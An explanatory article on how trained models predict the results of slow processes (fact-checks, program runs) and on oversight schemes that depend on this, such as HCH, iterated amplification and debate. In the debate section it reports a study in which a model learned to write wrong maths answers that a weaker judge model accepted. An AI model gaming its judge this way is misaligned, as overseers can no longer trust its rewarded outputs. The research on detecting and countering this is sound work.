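# How reliably learned models predict the outcomes of long deliberations

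## What does it mean to predict the outcome of a long deliberation?

Predicting the outcome of a deliberation means guessing the conclusion that a slower process would reach if it ran to its end. The slow process can be a computer program with many steps, a search through the moves of a game, a long piece of written reasoning, or a person or panel working through a hard question. The predictor is a trained model that takes much less time and money to run than the process itself. Several proposals for supervising AI systems depend on such predictions, in which a model learns to predict what careful human oversight would conclude and then substitutes for it.

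Fact-checking is a good example. In a 2012 interview, Mitt Romney said that while he was governor of Massachusetts, "we" had cut the government, not just slowed its growth. Anyone can guess within seconds whether that is true, but being confident takes research. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, report that a professional may need several hours or days to check one claim. Fact-checks often arrive too late to matter. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) followed 63 narratives on X that fact-checkers eventually took up. The median first fact-check came four days after the narrative appeared, and by then 79% of the posts were already out. A platform that wants to flag a false claim while people are still sharing it needs a model that can predict the verdict immediately.

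### Three ways to get the answer

A fact-check has too many moving parts to show how prediction works, so take a four-line program instead. It adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
total = 0
for i in range(1, n + 1):
    total = total + i
print(total)
```

Suppose a program adds the integers from 1 to n, one at a time. With n = 100, it performs a hundred additions and prints 5,050. A model is given the code and the value of n, and has to predict what the program will print without running it.

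The predictor can answer immediately, giving a number with no written working before it. The sum for n = 100 is famous enough to recall from memory. The sum for n = 137 is less well known, so a predictor with only a feel for how such sums grow might predict 9,400 when the program prints 9,453.

To add the numbers from 1 to n, the predictor can write out every running total (1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on). Such a record of a program's successive states is called an execution trace. This works if every addition is right, but the predictor then does all the work of the slow process, far less efficiently than a computer would. For n = 1,000,000 the approach is impractical. Models also don't reliably write out every step. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) found that they skipped steps more often as procedures grew from 5 steps to 95.

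A model can also find a shortcut for adding the numbers from 1 to n. If you write the numbers in a row and then again underneath in reverse order, each column adds up to n + 1. There are n columns, so twice the sum is n(n + 1), and the sum is n(n + 1)/2. For n = 137, that is 137 × 138 / 2 = 9,453. However large n is, this takes one addition, one multiplication and one halving, instead of a loop that adds the numbers one at a time.

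Ordinary software already does this in places. Godbolt (2025), in *When compilers surprise you*, gave a summing loop much like this one to two compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. GCC kept the loop but handled two numbers on each pass. Clang replaced the loop with a few instructions equivalent to v(v − 1)/2, where v is the value at which the loop stops (Godbolt's loop leaves v itself out of the sum). GCC's version still takes twice as long when v doubles, while Clang's takes the same time for any v.

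*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a neural network that reproduces a process of T steps with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T. The simplest case is a switch that someone flips many times. Following the switch flip by flip takes as many steps as there are flips, but a single layer can find its final position by counting all the flips at once and checking whether the count is odd. Networks learned shortcuts through ordinary training on a wide variety of such tasks, but their accuracy fell on sequences of lengths that the training examples had not covered. Unlike the formula n(n + 1)/2 for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, which is proven for every n, a learned shortcut is not guaranteed to work at every length.

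An immediate, correct answer of 9,453 might come from memory, a shortcut inside the network, or luck, and it can be hard to tell which from the outside. Testing other values of n helps, because memory fails on unusual values and a brittle shortcut fails beyond the training range.

### What happens inside the predictor

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The weights are arranged in layers, and each layer transforms the output of the previous layer. A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers, and returns a probability for every possible next token.

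A forward pass is one run of the model from the input to the next token, and it has a fixed number of layers. This limit causes most of the trouble with immediate answers. Whether the summing loop runs five times or five million times, the model has the same number of layers to produce each token of its answer. A layer can do many computations in parallel, which is how a single layer can solve the switch problem. But the model cannot add layers when a problem has more steps that depend on one another.

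A language model can get around this limit by writing a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so later passes can use a subtotal from an earlier one, as if it were on scratch paper. This lets a network with a few dozen layers carry out thousands of steps in sequence. But each token requires another forward pass, so the reasoning can itself become a slow process.

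Training sets the model's weights using examples, each of which pairs an input with the desired output, called its label. It adjusts the weights to make the label more probable given the input. In distillation, the labels come from a slower process, and the fast model learns to reproduce that process's outputs. Labels take almost no effort to obtain when the slow process is a program, but a great deal when it is a person. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, by the research organisation Ought, estimates that one careful judgment, which provides a single label, could take five hours. Ought became interested in predicting such judgments through iterated distillation and amplification, in which models learn to predict the judgments of people helped by earlier models. Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a related arrangement, in which a predictor answers in place of a person who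 would need days to think, and consults that person only 1% of the time.

When a predictor makes 99% of the decisions, it is important to know when it is guessing. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives each of a thousand claims an 80% chance of a "False" verdict, about 800 of them will get one. A model can be calibrated but uninformed. For example, one that answers 50% to everything is perfectly calibrated on a set of claims that splits evenly, but it is useless. A model that is both informed and calibrated can pass the doubtful cases to a human, which for many purposes is nearly as good as being right.

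### The truth and the verdict

A model that assesses Romney's claim could be predicting either whether the government of Massachusetts really shrank or what PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, would publish about the claim. These are easy to confuse because the answers usually coincide.

*Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) describes how PolitiFact reaches its verdicts. A writer researches the claim and recommends one of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and a panel of at least three editors decides. They judge the claim by the information available when the speaker made it, and they place the burden of proof on the speaker. After a serious mistake, the panel meets again and may change the ruling. *Behind the Meter* (Adair, 2007) mentions that reviewers had occasionally overruled the reporter. Anyone predicting the verdict has to learn these rules and how the editors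 apply them. For instance, a true claim that its speaker cannot back up might well get a poor rating.

*"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how much the procedure matters by comparing PolitiFact with another site, Snopes. The two sites gave the same rating to 69.6% of 749 matching claims, so a model that predicted Snopes perfectly would miss PolitiFact's exact rating on about three of these claims in ten. Hardly any of the disagreements were about facts, and only one pair of verdicts truly contradicted each other. Different rating scales explained 98 of the disagreements, a different focus explained 59, and slight differences between the claims explained another 57. In a typical case, both sites checked a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise and found that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim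 "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.

Predicting the outcome of one careful process comes close to predicting the outcome of another if the question is roughly whether a claim is right, but not if the question is what the exact output will be. Agreement between two sites is also weaker evidence than it looks, since both can make the same mistake.

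The difference between truth and conclusion is easiest to see in a program with a bug. If the summing loop uses `n` instead of `n + 1`, a common mistake in Python, it stops one number early. With n = 100, it prints 4,950, so that is the correct prediction of its output, even though the numbers from 1 to 100 sum to 5,050. Clang's formula correctly gives the result of the loop Godbolt wrote, which also leaves out the last number.

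People also make errors when they deliberate. In one experiment in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), a predictor that was given the true answers and reported them with full confidence did worse at predicting people's slow judgments than always guessing 50%.

*Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's slides for a talk on the same project, gives two reasons for predicting the judgment rather than the truth. Many of the slow judgments worth predicting depend on preferences, so there is no fact for them to match. Even where there is a fact, the available labels are expert judgments, some of them wrong. The second reason is more of a concession than a defence, because a model trained on those labels learns the experts' mistakes along with their knowledge and is penalized for correct answers that differ from theirs.

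### Programs as a stand-in for deliberation

Most of the precise evidence about fast predictors comes from predicting the output of programs, for practical reasons. Running a program gives the right answer, so no panel has to judge it. Predicting the verdict is also the same as predicting the truth, because the right answer is whatever the program prints, even if it has bugs. And a script can generate any number of new test cases, of any length.

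In *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025) tested whether results on code carry over to reasoning in ordinary language. They wrote word problems in which several characters trade goods, paired them with equivalent programs made of additions and subtractions, and varied the length from 10 to 50 operations. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which are now old models. On the simplest problems, the models' accuracy on the two versions matched closely. For sorting and ranking it matched much less closely, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o unexpectedly found the code version easier on the harder cases. The comparison covers only word problems that have an exact equivalent in code, and La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that not all reasoning has one.

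The effect of length is hard to isolate. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tests a model on the same program with a short input and a long one. In one example, the short input makes a loop run 5 times and the program prints 9, while the long input makes the loop run 1,002 times and the program prints 251,502. The longer run also involves bigger numbers and a longer answer, and in other programs the longer input may cause different branches to run. A drop in accuracy between the two runs therefore combines the effects of more steps and harder steps.

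The larger worry is that a program is an unusual kind of deliberation. It follows fixed rules and exercises no judgment. Barring deliberate randomness, it produces the same output every time it runs on the same input, whereas a different panel of editors might settle on a different rating. Programs are also sensitive to small errors. *DuET* (2026), which uses language models to predict the outputs of software tests, notes that a single mistake in a long execution can derail the entire computation. In the summing loop, a subtotal that is 10 too high only makes the final answer 10 too high. But if a program uses the subtotal to decide what to do next, one wrong digit can change every step that follows.

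Cutting deliberation short tends to harm human judgments less than calculations. Evans and colleagues note that a person partway through a long calculation may have no idea of the answer, but a quick guess about many real-world questions is already somewhat accurate and improves with time. In Evans's example, an imaginary judge named Alice gives Romney's claim a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% after about five minutes, 25% after nine and 0% after long research. Her estimates mostly move toward her final answer, so a predictor could learn something from the early ones. A second imaginary judge, Bob, starts at 55% and has settled on 70% by nine minutes, so it also matters whose early guesses the predictor is using.

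In these respects programs are the harder test, so a model that fails to trace a thousand-step loop might still predict an editor's verdict quite well. But programs are easier in another respect, because the code and the input contain everything that determines the output. PolitiFact's verdict on Romney depended on budget figures and interviews that a writer still had to track down, and a model that has to answer at once must either already have that information or guess.

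## Which training schemes rely on predicting what slow oversight would conclude?

The proposals for supervising AI with predicted human judgments differ in how much deliberation a single prediction replaces.

### Considered judgment

The most direct proposal is an Arbital essay by Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who introduced IDA. It starts by describing an ideal for the predictor to aim at. In its example, a fact-checker has a few days to decide whether Romney really cut the government of Massachusetts. The fact-checker has a computer, colleagues to consult, and an oracle that instantly answers any question with whatever the same fact-checker would have concluded after a few days on that question, with the same oracle to help. The fact-checker could ask how big the state budget was when Romney took office and when he left, and get answers as careful as if they had spent a few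 days on each. The conclusion they reach this way is their considered judgment about the claim.

The definition is circular, but Christiano states it precisely. In his version, J is the oracle, and R(Q, J) is the answer the person gives to question Q after a few days with J's help. J reflects the person's considered judgment if J(Q) = R(Q, J) for every Q, which means that more thinking with J's help never changes J's answers. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, as long as its answers can be partly random.

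The theorem doesn't guarantee that J is good. If the person repeated whatever the oracle told them, any J would satisfy the equation. Christiano also considers an answer that leads anyone who reads it to give that same answer to whatever question they were working on. The hope is that a careful person would catch such failures, since the oracle makes it easy to check every step.

A good J would be powerful enough to let someone who never does more than one addition get a million-step sum right. To find what the summing loop prints for n = 1,000,000, the person could do one addition, write down the new subtotal and ask J what the loop prints if it continues from there. J's answer is, by definition, what the person would say after doing one more addition and asking J again.

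No such oracle exists, so Christiano substitutes a prediction algorithm. The algorithm is given a log of earlier questions and answers, and J(Q) is its prediction of the answer that would follow Q in that log. Answering a question usually takes a single call to the predictor, but occasionally the person works through a training question properly, with J's help, and adds the result to the log. If the predictions are perfect, which is a strong assumption, J(Q) equals R(Q, J), and J is the oracle from the definition. In the summing loop, one call replaces all million additions.

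Christiano found a problem with using random files as training questions. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so a predictor could answer 99.999% of them correctly while getting every sensible question wrong. He proposes that the predictor also learn which questions people put to J, and that the training questions be drawn from those.

### Humans consulting HCH

Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, also by Christiano, calls the idealised limit of this idea HCH, a recursive acronym for the title. HCH is a person with access to a machine that answers questions by perfectly imitating that person. The imitated person can consult the same kind of machine, and so on without end.

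You can picture HCH as an office staffed by copies of one person. Suppose the copy at the top asks three questions, and each goes to another copy who asks three more. HCH has no bottom level, but an office that stopped ten levels below the top would need 88,573 copies. If each worked for an hour, answering one question would take more than forty years of one person's full-time work.

Nobody can run HCH, but a real predictor P can stand in for the perfect imitation. Christiano defines the result, HCH^P, as P's prediction of what humans consulting HCH^P would say. It can't be more capable than P, and Christiano doubts it would even match P. Capability is also in tension with safety, because a more guarded person gets less out of the system but is more likely to keep it in line with their own judgment.

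### Iterated distillation and amplification

HCH^P needs a predictor that can jump straight to the conclusion of the whole office. IDA builds up to that conclusion one level at a time. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the human expert H and the model in training X. They write Amplify^H(X) for the team made up of H and several copies of X, which can solve harder problems than X can alone. Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

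1. H receives a question Q and asks a subquestion, which X answers. After a fixed number of subquestions, H gives a final answer A. The system records the whole exchange.
2. Another model, H', learns from these records to predict H's part: which subquestion comes next, and what final answer H gives after seeing X's replies.
3. H' takes over from H. Working with copies of X, it answers many more questions and produces a large set of question-answer pairs.
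4. X learns to give A immediately when it sees Q.

At first the model X answers at random, so the human H ignores it, and X can learn to answer only the questions that H can answer unaided. Once X can answer those, H can use it to answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. X is always trained to match a team slightly more capable than itself, because the team consists of H and X together.

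H' only has to predict one small piece of human work, such as the next subquestion, while X has to predict the result of the entire exchange, which includes earlier predictions by X. After ten rounds of training, one call to X stands in for roughly ten levels of delegation, although each label took at most one level of new work. Christiano and colleagues hope X will approximate "an exponentially large team of copies of H". They discard the decomposition after training, and X may well reach its answers in a completely different way than the team would.

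### Learning to multiply 384 by 19

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, illustrate IDA with multiplication. They didn't build this example, but it is easy to follow by hand. It uses one model for both jobs, splitting problems up and answering them. The model can already add. It learns one-digit products and multiplication by 10 from correct answers, and it learns from human demonstrations how to split a hard product into easier ones. For 384 × 19, the splitting goes like this:

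```
384 × 19 = 300 × 19 + 84 × 19
300 × 19 = 300 × 10 + 300 × 9 = 3,000 + 2,700 = 5,700
 84 × 19 =  80 × 19 +  4 × 19 = 1,520 +    76 = 1,596
384 × 19 = 5,700 + 1,596 = 7,296
```

Some of these pieces need to be split again. For example, 4 × 19 becomes 4 × 10 + 4 × 9. Working through the whole tree every time would be slow for a model.

IDA starts at the bottom of the tree instead. The model works out 4 × 19 by splitting it, gets 76, and then trains on that answer until it can give 76 in a single call. It does the same with many other products of about that difficulty, then moves on to harder ones. Once it can do 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 in one call each, 384 × 19 takes only two calls and an addition. The answer, 7,296, becomes a label for the next round of training, after which the model should answer 384 × 19 in one call as well. If every round worked perfectly, the model would eventually answer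 79,332 × 2,927 in one call, and nobody would need to run the full tree for a problem that size.

Evans and colleagues warn that iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) may well not work. A small neural network can't learn to multiply large numbers in a single call, even from correct answers. IDA makes this harder because the model learns from its own answers. If it calculates 84 × 19 as 1,586 instead of 1,596, its training label for 384 × 19 will be 7,286 instead of 7,296.

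They also warn that, in general, no network of any size can compress an exponential tree of calls into a single call. If every question splits into two, thirty levels of splitting produce about a billion questions at the bottom, while a single call still passes through the same fixed number of layers. The work in multiplication grows much more slowly. The schoolbook method needs six one-digit products for 384 × 19 and only twenty for 79,332 × 2,927.

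Evans and colleagues don't think this makes IDA unworkable. They point out that AlphaZero's network approximates an exponential search through game positions well enough to play strongly. They also suggest falling back on the slow process when the fast answer is likely to be wrong.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested IDA on five kinds of puzzle, which grew during training until they had up to 64 elements:

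- **Permutation powering:** find where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle up to 63 times.
- **Sequential assignments:** find the value of a variable in a list of definitions, many of which depend on other variables.
- **Wildcard search:** add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*.
- **Shortest path:** find the distance between two points in a network of one-way links.
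- **Union find:** find the label shared by all the points connected to a given point.

In the shuffling puzzle, the expert finds where an item lands after 40 shuffles by asking where it lands after 20, and then where an item in that new position would land after another 20. Each of those questions splits in half again, until the expert only needs the result of a single shuffle, which it can look up. The full decomposition contains 40 lookups.

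The model was a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with six layers to read the puzzle and three more to answer questions about it. A hand-written program took the place of the human expert and split up the questions, because using real people would have introduced complications, according to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018).

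IDA did almost as well as ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on correct answers to puzzles of every size. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. But it would save a human expert a lot of work, because it consulted the expert program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle type, whereas supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers.

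These results show that the training loop can be stable even though the model learns largely from its own answers. They are weaker evidence that a model can predict a long deliberation, because the puzzles have shortcuts that a tree of human judgments might not have. OpenAI notes that all five have direct solutions, which the researchers pretended not to know. For the shuffles, you can combine two shuffles into one, then combine two of those to get four, and reach 32 after five doublings. A network can do each doubling for all 64 items in parallel, so nine layers may well be enough.

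The researchers also chose the training questions so that every subquestion would come up reasonably often, which resolves Christiano's earlier worry about random questions. In a realistic setting, someone would have to work out which subquestions people will ask. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can break real problems down this way, or whether a model could learn to imitate them if they did.

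### When the answer is easier to learn than the working

One objection to IDA is that the subquestions can be harder to learn than the original question. Suppose a chemist wants to predict a property of a molecule. With enough measurements, an ordinary neural network might learn to predict it directly. In IDA, the labels come from a person who breaks the problem into subquestions, and someone who knows quantum mechanics would break it into the steps of a quantum simulation. The model would then have to learn to answer questions about all those steps, which could be much harder than predicting the property. If the person doesn't know quantum mechanics, the subquestions would have to include discovering it.

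Christiano and colleagues had argued that breaking a task down is always easier than solving it without help. That may be true, but the objection is about how hard the pieces are to answer.

Christiano accepts that, for IDA to work, learning the full set of subtasks can't be much harder than learning the task. The model must be able to learn the answers at each level, but the running time of the full tree doesn't matter, and Christiano expects it to be extremely long. A complete tree with no distillation would solve the molecule problem easily, but with distillation after every level, many branches would get stuck because the model couldn't learn to handle them.

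Christiano replies that IDA only has to find whatever structure lets an ordinary model predict the property, so the decomposition doesn't have to go through quantum mechanics. Sometimes that structure will be a pattern nobody can explain, and then someone has to make a separate argument that relying on it is safe. Another possibility is to train a model directly on the measurements and let the person consult it as a tool. Christiano agrees that IDA might end up looking similar to this.

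This is a reasonable answer for molecules, because the measurements exist. It helps much less with the problems that motivated IDA. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system, where data on the long-term results would take ten years to arrive and part of the question is what the city should value. The decomposition is the main source of labels for such problems, so if the model can't learn to answer the subquestions, there is little else to train on.

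### Debate and its judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a different way to extend limited human oversight. Two AI agents train by debating questions against each other in short statements, and a person decides which agent said the most true and useful things.

In one example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the opening answers would pick Bali, one who stopped after Alice's reply would pick Alaska, and one who heard everything would go back to Bali. The debate therefore ends when one of the agents expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind, rather than when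 the judge feels ready to decide. This requires the agent to predict how a longer argument would go.

Debate can also settle long calculations. Suppose Alice falsely claims that the summing loop prints 9,400 for n = 137. She also has to state the subtotal at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They keep halving the disputed part, and after at most eight rounds they disagree about a single addition, which anyone can check. For n = 1,000,000 it takes about twenty rounds. The judge does almost no work, but Bob has to know the correct subtotals, either by running the loop or by predicting them accurately.

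Irving and colleagues see no need to hold the debate once the model is trained. The model can just give its opening answer, which amounts to a prediction of what would have won. Because human time is expensive, they also suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. They assume that judging is easier than debating, so the trained judge could be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data. Showing the same debates to the model and to people would reveal how closely their verdicts agree.

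Later versions of debate assign the task of prediction differently. In the formal model in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), people answer only the questions that come up when the verifier checks an argument, while the debaters have to predict what people would say. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, whose only task is prediction, gives each a probability. The prover then uses those probabilities to decide which subclaim to debate next.

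A trained judge also has to stay accurate when debaters are rewarded for persuading it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a weaker language model as the judge. When the model only had to submit solutions, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. But the critic only helped once the researchers limited the length of its critiques, because the judge favoured long arguments and the critic had been winning almost every time by writing more.

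In debate, the judge may not have to predict where a very long argument would lead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of debater and judge models on coding and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs. In those, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of only summarising them. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. But the problems had checkable answers and the models had not been trained to debate, so rebuttals might matter more elsewhere.

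Both experiments scored the judge against the correct answer, so they did not test whether a model reaches the verdict a person would, which is what Irving and colleagues' judge is trained to do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) offers discouraging early evidence on that question. A model that keeps its first opinion where a person would have changed their mind will get the person's verdict wrong in exactly the cases where the debate mattered.

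### What each scheme needs from its predictor

The schemes ask for quite different predictions, and a model could be good enough for one and useless for another.

| Scheme and predictor | What it predicts | What it has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Considered judgment: the prediction algorithm | A person's answer after a few days of work with the predictor's help | The final answer in one call, on the questions people really ask |
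| HCH^P: the predictor P | The answer of a person who can consult HCH^P | The conclusion of a whole tree of consultations |
| IDA: the human predictor H' | The expert's next subquestion or final answer | One short step, even as X's replies change during training |
| IDA: the model X | The answer that the expert and several copies of X would reach together | One more level of the tree each round, accurately enough to supply the next round's labels |
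| Debate: the debaters | Which answer and which arguments would win | Where a line of argument would end if it continued |
| Debate: the trained judge | A person's verdict on the debate | The human verdict, even when the debaters have trained to win over the judge |

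## How accurately do models predict what a program will do?

The best models now predict the output of short, simple functions almost perfectly. On harder programs with long runs, a strong model that reasons in writing first still gets about a quarter of the outputs wrong. With little or no written reasoning, models get most of them wrong.

### From nine-digit sums to Python functions

In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a neural network to read short programs one character at a time and predict what they print. The programs were simple enough for a computer to run in one pass with a small, fixed amount of memory. In the best-known result, the network added two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. This was easier than it sounds because the network received the correct earlier digits before predicting each new one, so one wrong digit couldn't affect the rest. Today's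 models predict the output of whole contest programs without such corrections.

In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) trained a network on the steps of a procedure as well as its answers. At each step, the network either took a basic action, such as writing a digit, or called a smaller procedure, such as adding one column. It learned to add and sort, but it became unreliable on inputs much longer than those it was trained on.

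Cai, Shi and Song (2017) fixed this in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* by letting a procedure call itself. To add two long numbers, the network adds the rightmost column, then calls the same procedure on the remaining columns with its memory wiped. Because it handles only one column at a time, the researchers could check every situation it might meet and prove that it would add numbers of any length correctly. This is close to Christiano's example of a person who does one addition and passes on the rest, except that the network actually performs every addition. Language models now handle far more varied programs, but without such a proof of accuracy.

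In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had language models write down a program's variables after every line before giving the output. The models were more accurate with this written working, called a scratchpad, than when they answered immediately. But *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models could take in only 512 tokens at once, so long runs didn't fit. Reasoning models now routinely write out their working, and many can take in over a hundred thousand tokens.

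Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) built CRUXEval, which became the standard test. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, chosen to avoid difficult arithmetic, and the model has to predict what each one returns for a given input. In a very easy example, the function adds "a" to the end of a string, so "x9j" becomes "x9ja". In October 2024, the top score was GPT-4's 82%. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99%, so CRUXEval can no longer separate the best models.

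However, a score of 99% doesn't always mean that a model can predict what these functions do. Spiess and colleagues made ten new inputs for each of 684 of the functions. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, but GPT-5.2 fell to 80%, and it got every input right for only 56% of the functions. Renaming the variables, which doesn't change what a function does, lowered GPT-5.2's score by about as much. GPT-5.2 may have seen the original questions in training, since CRUXEval has been public since 2024. The researchers ran every model at its default settings, so some of the difference between models could come from how much each one reasons by default.

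### The same program on a short and a long input

CRUXEval's functions finish too quickly to show what happens on long runs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, from October 2026, uses 400 cases based on 371 Python and C++ programs. Most are solutions to hard contest problems. The rest are 30 textbook algorithms and 30 inputs to a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The model sees the code and the input but can't run anything. Each case has four questions:

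- What does the program print on a short input?
- What does it print on a long input?
- Partway through a loop on the long input, what values do certain variables have?
- What values do the same variables have just after that loop ends?

One of the contest programs reads a string of zeros and ones. Here is its main loop, with clearer variable names and a few lines merged:

```
zeros = ones = total = 0
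for ch in s:
    if ch == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total = total + ones
print(total)
```

The short input is 00110, which takes five passes through the loop:

| Character | zeros | ones | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. The long input is "01" repeated 501 times, so following the loop takes 1,002 passes, but a formula gives the total directly. The total is 2 after the first pair of characters, then 6, 12, 20 and 30 after the next four. Each pair adds 2 more than the pair before, so the total after k pairs is k(k + 1). For 501 pairs, that is 501 × 502 = 251,502, twice what the summing loop prints for n = 501.

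The third question is what the values are after 501 passes, or 250 full pairs and one more 0. After 250 pairs, the total is 250 × 251 = 62,750. The extra 0 raises `ones` to 500 and the total to 63,250. After the loop ends, `ones` is back down to 2. A model could find all of this by following the loop or by spotting the pattern.

The researchers tested four models, three of them with reasoning both on and off. These are the percentages of correct answers:

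| Model and reasoning setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
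| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Reasoning makes by far the biggest difference to accuracy. Over all four questions, it raised accuracy from 25% to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 9% to 64% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 6% to 39% for Qwen3.8-27B. The GPT comparison probably understates the effect, because that model's lowest setting still allows minimal reasoning. With reasoning off, DeepSeek and Qwen already failed on most short runs, so their accuracy could not fall much further on long ones.

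The low scores for values after the loop are surprising, since the program has to pass through that point before it prints its final output. GPT-5.6 Sol got the output right in 77% of long runs but the earlier values in only 64%. Perhaps models sometimes predict the output without keeping track of those variables. But the question about the earlier values is also harder in other ways, because the model has to give several values at once in a fixed format, and the code contains extra lines to mark the stopping point.

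GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning correctly answered 6 of the 120 NetworkX questions, and no other setting answered any. The questions cover only one routine, so the results are weak evidence about library code in general.

### Is it the length?

Models did clearly worse on long inputs. In each of 2,397 comparisons, a model predicted what the same Python program would do with a short input and with a long one. The model was right on the short input and wrong on the long one in 528 comparisons, and the reverse in 147. With high reasoning, the figures were 339 and 26.

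A longer input can also change the branches, the numbers and the answer, so the researchers don't conclude that the number of steps causes the difference. In the example above, the longer run is harder in one way because its answer has six digits instead of one, but easier in another because its input has a perfectly regular pattern that the short one lacks.

The researchers also tested whether answers to the same kind of question were wrong more often for longer runs, after adjusting for the model, the source of the programs and the most data each program held at once. Each doubling in the number of steps was associated with about 5% higher odds of an error, but the result was also compatible with no effect. Another version of the analysis gave a larger effect, but its measures of length and memory were so closely related that their effects are hard to separate. For future work, the researchers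 suggest a cleaner test that keeps the branches the same and changes only the number of repeats.

Knowing a shortcut may not be enough to predict the result correctly, either. In a small trial with 12 hard programs, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a true and useful fact about each one, such as a rule linking one pass of a loop to the next. Its score rose only from 24 to 26 correct answers out of 36, and it didn't improve at all when it also had to explain its reasoning. In some explanations, it stated the rule correctly but then made a mistake in the arithmetic or in copying out the result.

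### Training a model on execution traces

Most models learn about code by reading it, just as they learn from any other text. Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *CWM*, describe a model from Meta that also learned from records of code running. This Code World Model has 32 billion weights, and its training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. To make them, the researchers ran each function and recorded its variables before every line. A simplified trace of the summing loop for n = 2 looks like this:

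```
n = 2                         next line:  total = 0
n = ..  total = 0             next line:  for i in range(1, n + 1):
n = ..  total = ..  i = 1     next line:  total = total + i
n = ..  total = 1   i = ..    next line:  for i in range(1, n + 1):
n = ..  total = ..  i = 2     next line:  total = total + i
n = ..  total = 3   i = ..    next line:  for i in range(1, n + 1):
n = ..  total = ..  i = ..    next line:  print(total)
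```

The two dots mean a value hasn't changed, which keeps the trace short. The model learns to predict the whole sequence, so it has to learn what each line does to the variables and which line runs next.

To find out what the traces contribute, Copet and colleagues trained smaller models with 8 billion weights on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised accuracy on CRUXEval, which tests how well a model predicts what code does, from 44.6% to 73.9%. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%.

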